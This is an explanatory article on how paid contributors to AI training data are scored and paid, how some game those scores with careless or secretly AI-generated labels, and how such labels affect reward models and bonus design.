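# Gaming of contributor scores in human feedback and training data supply

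## How people and firms that supply training data are paid and scored

Companies that build AI models train them partly on text and judgements that people are paid to produce. Some workers write the kind of answer a chatbot should give. Others compare a model's answers and mark which is better. "Contributor" covers both these workers and the firms, or vendors, that recruit them and sell their work to AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

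A developer that buys a million judgements cannot reread them all, so developers and vendors score their contributors instead. They mix in questions with known answers, compare workers with one another, or, more rarely, measure how much a model improves after training on someone's data. A good score brings money or further work, so a contributor can profit by raising the score without supplying better data. This wastes the developer's money and harms the model, because the developer trains it on careless and careful judgements alike.

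### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Preference data are records of which of two or more model answers a person judged better. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show how hundreds of OpenAI contractors review answers. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt without the username. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. Under one instruction guide, replies should be accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so the job involves both fact-checking and taste.

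If the worker prefers the first answer, the record holds the prompt, both answers and a label marking that preference. A vendor reviews the record before delivering the data to the developer. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, says in *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* that AI agents check each annotation against the project's quality rules and human experts handle the edge cases.

The developer uses many such records to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. The usual version, which Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, take as their starting point, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

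$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal numbers each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-numbered answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted chances fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers, so the worker's click has a small effect on what millions of people read.

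Developers pay data vendors under contracts. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026), the vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots). Palazzolo (2026), in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, reports that individual research teams often make their own deals, worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, while OpenAI manages its vendors through a central data team.

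The vendor in turn pays the worker, sometimes through another company. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes this arrangement for Google's raters. The vendor GlobalLogic employs some of them directly, and at least seven staffing firms employ the rest. A few developers hire workers directly. One of the reporters in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* worked for xAI, training its chatbot Grok.

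### Hourly rates, task rates and rejected work

Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, pays by the task. The hourly figures it quotes for projects only reflect the effort it expects a task to take. If it expects five tasks an hour on a $30-an-hour project, each task is worth $6, so a worker who finishes ten in an hour can earn $60 and one who finishes three can earn $18. Mindrift pays only for tasks that are submitted before they expire and pass a quality check.

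A worker's hourly earnings equal the number of tasks submitted per hour, times the price per task, times the share that passes. At $6 a task, a worker who submits five careful tasks in an hour earns $30 if they all pass. A worker who rushes through ten in the same time earns $36 even if checkers reject four. Doubling speed therefore raises earnings unless the pass rate falls by at least half or the platform removes people who fail too often.

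Other firms mix the two kinds of pay. Scale AI's platform Outlier offers hourly or per-task rates from $10 to $50 an hour, set for each task, and says some projects carry "additional rewards based on specific outcomes". A content-reviewer job on UNC Charlotte's job board is advertised at an estimated $14 an hour for rating search results, with earnings that vary with quality and productivity. Nominally hourly work can also resemble piecework. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the system might allow, and pay for, five minutes to check a three-hour video.

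Estimates of pay vary widely by source. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with a grievance. A Venezuelan worker in Colombia told the news agency AFP that he or she earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026, with a median of $50 an hour. Many of these were for specialists, and advertised rates don't account for idle time. In the US survey, two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents were paid for waiting.

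### Checks, and what follows from failing them

Many vendors require workers to take a qualification test before their first paid task. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 53 percent of workers said they were not paid for taking it. Human or AI reviewers then check submitted work, and customers may check it too. Scale AI's *Pro* documentation describes a page where a customer can audit a random sample of finished tasks.

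Vendors also hide gold questions, whose answers the buyer already knows, among ordinary ones. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on the engineering blog of the health-AI company Qure.ai, reports that the vendor Appen hides test questions in workers' queues and that Scale runs what it calls benchmark tasks. For judgements of taste, somebody first has to decide the correct answer. In an early project for OpenAI, Scale AI gave a small subset of tasks to several trusted labellers and kept as benchmarks the tasks on which almost all of them agreed, so the known answer was the one most of them had given.

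The remaining common check compares workers with each other. Two people label the same item, and frequent mismatches count against one or both. Qure.ai's engineers chose hidden answer keys instead, reasoning that agreement measures reliability, not correctness. If three transcribers mishear a muffled word the same way, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. The engineers grant that with thirty annotators, statistical methods can compensate for such errors. Those methods work when people's mistakes are independent, but much less well when everyone makes the same one.

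Most of the workers in these accounts are paid for hours or approved tasks, not directly for measured improvement of a model. Outlier could be an exception, since it does not define its "specific outcomes", and a few systems outside ordinary labelling do pay by measured contribution. According to Liu and colleagues, one practical reason labelling firms don't is that a developer mixes data from many people and AI models before training, so it cannot judge one annotator's performance from the finished model. Scale AI likewise lists its assessment of each contributor's "skill, integrity, and fit" separately from improving model performance. Payment to the vendor as a whole is probably tied more closely to model improvement, because a developer that sees no benefit from one batch can buy the next elsewhere.

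Scores determine who keeps working. Vendors often use automated systems that flag workers who miss certain metrics and may suspend them until they pass a new test. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. Vendors also dismiss people for using AI. One rater said Telus scores workers weekly on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a required accuracy of 97 percent. Yet 86 percent of survey respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. The vagueness may be partly deliberate. Amazon told a worker on its Mechanical Turk platform that it revealed little about suspensions in order to stop scammers. Secret metrics are harder to game, but honest workers also find them harder to meet.

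### What the buyer cannot see

Effort is the time and attention a worker spends on an item, and it leaves no reliable trace in the label. A considered click and a random one look identical. Liu and colleagues represent effort by a number θ between 0 and 1, which the worker chooses and the company cannot observe, and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_1-r_2)}}$$

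A worker with θ at 1 is fully committed, while a worker with θ at 0 has a 50 percent chance of picking either answer, whatever the answers are. If answer 1 leads by 2, a worker with θ at one half picks it 73 percent of the time. A fully committed worker picks the better answer at the same rate when the lead is only 1. To distinguish the half-hearted worker from the careful one, the buyer would need to know the size of the lead, which is what it is paying workers to find out.

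Some items have ground truth, a correct answer that somebody can check, such as a sum or whether a program runs. Checking may take nearly as much work as doing the task. Other items, such as which of two condolence messages is warmer, have no correct answer to check against. If careful readers split 70 to 30 on such an item, a careful worker will disagree with the majority 30% of the time, and a worker who answers at random will disagree 50% of the time. A buyer would need roughly sixty items with that same split to tell the two workers apart with a 5% chance of error either way, assuming the buyer knew the split in advance.

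### Signals, effort and equilibrium in a small example

Economists treat this as a problem of designing a payment rule, or mechanism, for people whose effort is hidden. Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, each receive the same pair of chatbot answers to a medical question. One answer is better, and it is equally likely to be either of the two. Reading both carefully takes effort that a worker values at $1. What the worker learns from examining the item is called a signal, and here it points to the better answer nine times in ten.

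The buyer doesn't know which answer is better, so it pays Ana and Ben $5 each if their choices match and nothing otherwise. If both read the answers and report honestly, they match 82 percent of the time (both right 81 percent, both wrong 1 percent). Each expects $4.10, or $3.10 after the $1 cost of effort. If Ana guesses while Ben keeps reading, she matches him half the time and expects $2.50, so she is better off reading. The same is true for Ben when Ana reads. Honest work is therefore an equilibrium here, meaning that neither worker gains by changing only their own strategy.

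Ana and Ben could also both pick whichever answer is longer, which takes almost no effort to judge. They would then match every time and earn $5 each. If length is unrelated to quality, a worker who goes back to reading the answers will match the other only half the time and net $1.50, so neither has a reason to switch back. The buyer pays more than before and learns only which answer is longer.

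A truthful mechanism is a payment rule under which honest, careful reporting is a best choice for the contributor. Paying a worker for matching another worker's answer is truthful only if the other worker is honest. Suppose instead that the buyer secretly knows the better answer and pays Ana $5 for finding it. Reading then earns her $3.50 on average after accounting for her effort, and guessing earns her $2.50, whatever the other worker, Ben, does. This rule is truthful only if Ana cannot pick out the test item and save her effort for it. Any claim that a scoring rule is truthful depends on conditions like these, and gaming usually starts when one of them does not hold.

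### Ways to raise a score

| Manipulation | What the contributor does | Where it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Labels items with little or no reading | Pay per task with few checks |
| AI-written answers | Passes off a model's text or judgement as their own | Pay per task; agreement with others who use similar models |
| Coordination | Follows a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer | Scores for matching other workers |
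| False names | Poses as several contributors | Limits per account; pay that depends on how many contributors share it |
| Copied data | Submits the same data again, or someone else's | Pay by quantity or by measured improvement |
| Altered data | Changes data to suit the buyer's test instead of the buyer's purpose | Pay by measured improvement |

Simple administrative rules hinder some of these. For example, a second content-reviewer advert on UNC Charlotte's job board allows only one person per household, which makes it somewhat harder to use a false name.

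In all six rows, cheating for pay means that a contributor skips the work or misreports its result because doing so pays better. Some bad labels are instead honest errors, where the worker examined the item and got it wrong, perhaps through the buyer's fault. Only 13 percent of respondents to a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and one fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause three-quarters of unusable work.

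Honest disagreement with a reviewer can lower a worker's score even when the worker has made no mistake. A former Outlier worker complained that projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective", and described a reviewer without business expertise marking down answers by someone who had it. Managers discouraged an appeal and advised submitting more good work to raise the average. A worker in that position can also protect the average by predicting the reviewer's opinion and reporting that, but the buyer then loses the independent opinion it was paying for.

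## How common careless and AI-generated labels are

Vendors dismiss people for submitting a chatbot's work as their own, and some contractors say this happens often. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who had used AI for "a little boost" shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hired two of the people Cox interviewed, says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

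A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, said they either paid "zero attention to the results" and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training.

Testimony like this shows that commercial feedback projects contain careless and AI-generated work, but not how much. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 contractors has dismissed 100 for using AI. If it caught half of those who used AI, then 2% of its contractors used it, but if it caught only one in fifty, then 50% did. Contractors also post suspicious work in Slack channels and ask whether it is AI-generated, and one told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But they post only work that already looks odd to them, and the colleagues who reply are also guessing.

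According to Futurism, leaked documents obtained by the magazine Inc. show that contributors also flooded Scale AI's "Bulba Experts", a programme for training Google's AI, with "spam" during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text, although the programme was supposed to employ experts. A company's internal record of a failure in its own product deserves more weight than one worker's impression, but this description doesn't establish how much of the work was spam.

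### Measurements on crowd work platforms

Most estimates come from studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, two marketplaces where researchers and companies recruit people for short online tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published an early and often repeated estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1, 2023, they paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new summaries.

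The classifier rated 46% of the summaries as more likely AI than human, and 33% as AI with at least 98% confidence. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for these figures together span 20% to 61%. According to keystroke logs, workers typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier judged all five to be human, which gives its ratings some support. The researchers deliberately chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their 33–46% range is not an estimate for crowd work in general.

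A larger team repeated the task on Prolific that July. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that AI had written 33–35% of 168 summaries. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% without restrictions. It fell to 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and displayed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Only 11 of the 31 workers with strong evidence of AI use, such as impossibly fast work or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

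Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted into every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI. These criteria applied to 8% of 50 Prolific workers and 84% of 49 MTurk workers. On MTurk, 41% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, so some of these accounts may have belonged to the same operation.

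*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific. Across three studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9% submitted text that their recorded keystrokes could not have produced, despite measures to deter this. The text could have come from AI or another outside source.

The two studies differ on whether these people do worse work. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. The 9% in the keystroke study outperformed honest participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The platforms probably explain much of the difference. By Xu and Malkin's percentages, 41 of their 46 suspects were on MTurk and nearly all the people they compared them with were on Prolific, so their result reflects the use of MTurk as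 much as the use of AI.

Higher figures for Prolific usually measure something broader. Stanford GSB describes a survey by Simone Zhang, Xu and Alvero in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text, which Xu and Malkin treat as an upper bound. People copy and paste for many reasons, and 31% of the responses in Xu and Malkin's main analysis involved copying or pasting at least once.

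### One percent of submissions, two-thirds of workers

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, collected ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI classifier then classified every conversation that overlapped with a task by whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. This method did not rely on participants admitting to AI use or on guesses about who wrote a text.

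Workers used ChatGPT in 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Yet 68% of the same workers had used it on at least one study. The second figure is so much higher because the average worker in the sample had made about 1,750 submissions, and using ChatGPT once was enough to be counted. The heaviest 5% of users, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Asking workers whether they have ever used AI will therefore give a far higher figure than counting the affected answers, and the count matters more to a buyer of labels.

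The 1% estimate could be too low because it leaves out other chatbots, and three-quarters of the workers used one of those more than once a month. It could also be too high, since it covers only regular ChatGPT users, who probably cheat with ChatGPT more than the average Prolific worker does. People willing to share their chat histories may have less to hide, which would lower the estimate, though they donated the histories months before the researchers asked for their work records.

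Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. Among the assisted submissions that reached a payment decision, 60 were for tasks whose instructions explicitly banned AI, and researchers paid for all of them.

Software that completes studies with no person involved seems to be rarer still on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 preprint by Gordon and colleagues, who flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sample providers but around 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers were so poor that the team suspected old-fashioned scripts instead of chatbots. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool it used. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI can get through online surveys, objected that outsiders could not test the tool. *The Hidden Costs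 of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used Prolific's checker on about 3,600 US and UK participants and found two possible bots, though that count is only as reliable as the checker.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The share was 60% among people with over five years' experience, who have run more studies and may know better what to look for. These are shares of researchers who noticed at least one case, so the share of answers that were AI-generated could still be low.

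None of these studies sampled a feedback vendor's workers. Vendors threaten dismissal, which should deter some people, but Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and vendor work is often both. For written work at a vendor, 1% is probably too low, and MTurk's 84% is a poor guide to rates outside MTurk.

### Why a copied label leaves little evidence

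Software that recognises AI writing looks for statistical habits in word choice and phrasing. It can fail even on whole paragraphs. In a 2023 test by Veselovsky and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Their own classifier reached 97–99% accuracy because it was built for the exact task and the likely model. The contractors who police OpenAI projects are told not to use GPTZero or any other detector because detectors are considered unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work, and they must not tell the people they check which signs they found.

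Detectors of AI-generated text rely on textual features, which preference labels don't have. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make this point about multiple-choice answers in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

A buyer could ask a chatbot the same question and see whether the worker's answer matches, but one match reveals very little. Suppose careful workers agree with the chatbot on 80% of pairs, a worker who copies it always agrees, and the buyer initially thinks 10% of workers copy. After one matching label, the chance that this worker copies rises from 10% to about 12%:

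$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.12$$

To detect AI-generated labels, a buyer needs a pattern across many labels and a good idea of which model the worker consulted. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended questions, but about 53% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other bounded answers.

Attention checks don't reliably show how common careless and AI-generated labels are. Prolific tells researchers that AI passes about 99.8% of standard attention checks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats its analysis without anyone who gave the same "yes" or "no" answer for all 20 texts, which catches the laziest workers but misses anyone who clicks at random.

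Some buyers monitor workers' behaviour instead. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) discarded labels from items where the worker had selected and copied the text. Workers could evade this check by photographing the screen. Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and 14% had no keystroke data, perhaps because the workers had disabled the logging.

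Fast completion is also a doubtful sign of AI-generated answers. Velutharambath and colleagues found that 64% of the researchers who reported seeing such answers had used it as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Another option is to have workers explain their choices. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to write a reason for 28% of their choices in the main phase, and the researchers removed annotators whose reasons looked pasted or AI-written. Written reasons provide text to check, but a good explanation doesn't prove that the choice was careful.

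Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) had 50 Prolific workers compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On some trials Wu secretly swapped the answers, so workers had to justify the one they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps, and their explanations for the rejected answer were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. These workers were not necessarily careless, but they could justify a choice they hadn't made, and a worker who clicks at random can do the same.

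### What disagreement says about effort

Published preference datasets rarely include keystrokes or chat histories, so most attempts to find careless labels in them start from disagreement, which is common. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, contains comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu reports that its labels matched the researchers' own judgements only 63% of the time and those of Wu's Prolific workers 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

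An agreement rate of 63% could mean that none of the workers' labels were careless, that most were, or anything in between. Suppose the researchers are always careful, and the only bad labels are random clicks. If careful people pick the more popular answer 75% of the time, two of them agree on about 63% of pairs, so carelessness isn't needed to explain the rate. If careful people pick it 90% of the time, two of them agree on 82% of pairs, and 59% of the workers' labels would have to be random to lower agreement to 63%. To narrow the range, a buyer has to know how often careful people would disagree.

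Raters seem to disagree often. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to identify likely causes. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and about a fifth involved prompts that could be read in more than one way. The researchers concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error.

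That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the method allows. The list of ten causes doesn't include inattention. If one rater clicked at random on a pair with a long and a short answer, someone reading it afterwards could easily attribute the disagreement to length. The study shows that disagreement often has a reasonable explanation available, which is enough to reject any rule that treats every dissenter as careless, but it doesn't establish how many dissenters had read the answers.

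Misunderstood instructions can look like carelessness too. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project on labelling car features in adverts, compared labels from 44 annotator identities with an AI model's labels and found two identities with very low agreement. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The researchers checked every affected record by hand and concluded that both had misread the task. A pay cut would have punished the misunderstanding without correcting it, which clearer instructions might have done.

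Automatic error-finding has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are probably wrong, on several public datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 48% of SHP and under 4% of HelpSteer. SHP comes from the votes of unpaid Reddit users, so careless paid workers can't explain the labels flagged there.

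Some of the flagged human labels seem to be mistakes, at least for training purposes. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's, and a chatbot trained on the altered data improved more than one trained on the original labels. This result doesn't show whether the original raters were lazy, confused or just unusual in their tastes.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

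Comparing one person's ratings with each other removes differences in taste between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for pairs of very similar items scored by the same rater. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, and found this in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

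Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

The 18.6% figure is an unreliable measure of the damage done by careless workers, for two reasons. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so part of the figure has nothing to do with inconsistency. A consistent rater can also be careless. Someone who gives every prompt the maximum harm score of 100 without reading it is perfectly consistent, so a filter for consistency would keep that person and push the average up.

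Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention is not the main cause of inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They think many raters had no real opinion to report, or made one up on the spot. Of 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, the researchers attributed 25 to the lack of any opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot.

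This reply is only partly convincing. A rater can pass an occasional check and skim everything else, and skimming would do the most harm where the content gives little to go on. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hello" could come from someone with no view about greetings or from someone who wasn't looking. The data probably includes both kinds of rater. A buyer would want to know the mix, because better monitoring can make careless raters read the content but won't help when raters have no opinion about it.

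### What bad labels do to a reward model

A reward model can survive a surprising number of random mistakes. If workers' labels would favour the better answer with probability *P*, and a share *s* of all labels gets swapped, the model sees the better answer win with probability

$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P)$$

If the better answer in a pair leads by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, *P* is 88%. With 10% of labels swapped, *P'* is 80% and the model learns a lead of 1.4. With 30% swapped, it learns a lead of only 0.6. Enough data will recover the right order at any swap rate below 50%. A random click is wrong half the time, so random clicks have the same effect as half as many swapped labels. On this pair, a saboteur who always picks the worse answer lowers the better answer's share of the labels about 2.3 times as much as someone clicking at random.

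Wu trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Those levels are equivalent to about a third and two-thirds of labels being random clicks. With 10% swapped, accuracy, the share of pairs the model puts in the right order, dropped by less than one percentage point. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss a contributor problem of that size.

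*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gentle decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

| Share of random training labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Enough wrong labels can make a chatbot's answers worse. Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers, then judged the choices with the model trained on unaltered labels. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, but the faulty reward model gave them higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

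Mistakes that workers share do much more harm than independent ones. Suppose careful workers pick the better of two answers 73% of the time, and the worse answer happens to be longer. If 40% of workers click at random, the better answer still gets 64% of the votes. If the same 40% always choose the longer answer, the better answer gets only 44%, and the model learns to rank the worse answer higher. Collecting more labels then makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

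The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward signal almost vanished, but swapping them on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. This is a problem for buyers because close pairs take the most effort to judge, so a worker who cuts corners has the most to gain by skipping them.

The contractor who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is probably right for one person acting alone, but a chatbot that many workers consult can give all of them the same wrong answer.

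### When the AI's label is as good as the worker's

Chatbots can do some labelling tasks better than human workers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT beat both crowd workers and trained annotators at labelling the topic, stance and relevance of texts, at about a thirtieth of MTurk's cost. In the 2023 Prolific experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier judged to be AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the ones it judged human. Asking workers not to use AI made the remaining human summaries slightly worse.

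*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites evidence that people still do better than models on sarcasm, ambiguity and subtle context. That evidence predates current models, so relying on it to justify human labels would be unwise.

A better reason to object to workers using chatbots is that the buyer can get a chatbot's opinion without them. A buyer who pays a person $6 for a judgement that a model would supply for a fraction of a cent has wasted nearly all of the $6, even if the judgement is good. If the question is one of taste, the buyer has also failed to measure what people prefer, which was the aim.

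Some projects openly allow AI help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose guidelines for human annotators covered the use of AI models and web search. A developer who knows that a label had AI help can account for that, for instance by not counting the label as an independent vote.

Secret AI use takes that option away. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers to one question had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the human answers, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. If five workers secretly consult the same chatbot about the same pair, the buyer pays for five opinions but gets one, and takes the workers' agreement as a sign that the label is reliable.

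## Paying by hidden test questions

A buyer who uses gold questions mixes them with ordinary items and compares each worker's answers with the known answers. The buyer then pays a bonus for a good score or removes workers with a bad one. As long as workers can't tell which items are gold questions, they have to treat every item as a possible test.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the default settings of Figure Eight, a labelling platform. A new worker first takes a quiz of ten gold questions, and after that one item in ten is gold. To count as trusted, a worker must answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right. Four is too few to rely on, because on questions with two possible answers, a guesser will get at least three out of four right 31% of the time. With 20 gold questions, a guesser reaches 70% only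 6% of the time. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, so 20 for 400 labels.

### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose that care costs a worker *c* per item, that a share *a* of items are gold, and that each correct gold answer earns a bonus *b*. The worker answers correctly with probability *p*₁ when careful and *p*₀ otherwise. Care then adds *ab*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) to the worker's expected pay per item, so it is worth the effort if

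$$a\,b\,(p_1-p_0) \ge c$$

If care costs $0.20 an item, 10% of items are gold, careful workers are right 95% of the time and guessers 50%, the bonus must be at least

$$b = \frac{0.20}{0.10 \times (0.95-0.50)} \approx \$4.44$$

At that bonus, a careful worker expects to earn 42 cents per item and a guesser 22 cents, so the difference just covers the cost of care. Halving the share of gold questions doubles the necessary bonus to $8.89, but workers collect it half as often, so the buyer's expected spending on bonuses stays the same. This only works if workers don't mind the extra risk and trust the buyer to pay. The threat of removal works similarly, with future earnings in place of the bonus.

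### When an AI model can pass the test

A careless worker doesn't have to guess. If a chatbot can answer the gold questions, the worker can copy its answers, and care adds much less to the score. With the other numbers unchanged, the necessary bonus rises steeply:

| Accuracy without care | Minimum bonus per correct gold answer | Expected bonus per item for a careful worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | $4.44 | $0.42 |
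| 80% | $13.33 | $1.27 |
| 90% | $40 | $3.80 |
| 94% | $200 | $19 |
| 95% | No bonus is enough | – |

In the last row, the chatbot is as accurate as a careful person, so working carefully doesn't raise a contributor's score. If the chatbot were equally accurate on the ordinary items, the buyer would waste money but lose little accuracy. The greater danger is that it matches careful people on the gold questions, which tend to be clear-cut, but does worse on the ordinary items.

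Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, an AI assistant is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker who makes an effort catches some of its mistakes. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer, and workers don't mind risk, expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* depends on how much effort the buyer wants. This minimum doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. More complicated payment rules, such as pass marks, might do better, but their minimum still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, in proportion to log(1/*p*) if workers don't mind risk. The proof covers gold questions and random spot checks. It extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who called the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains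 that reviewers have to spend effort on output that is almost always correct.

Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't be negative. Without that limit, the buyer in the 90% row could charge workers $3.60 per item up front and still pay $40 for each correct gold answer. On average, a careful worker would net 20 cents per item, which equals the cost of care, and a copier would break even. Few people would pay a stranger for the chance to label data, so this scheme is of little practical use.

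Yin and colleagues also propose a more practical remedy. A buyer who provides the AI assistant can make it give a wrong answer on a random 10% of items and pay a bonus to workers who correct it. Workers who copy the assistant get none of these items right, so a bonus of $2.11 is enough to make careful work more profitable than copying, however accurate the assistant is on other items. The buyer still has to pay $4.44 to deter guessing on two-answer questions.

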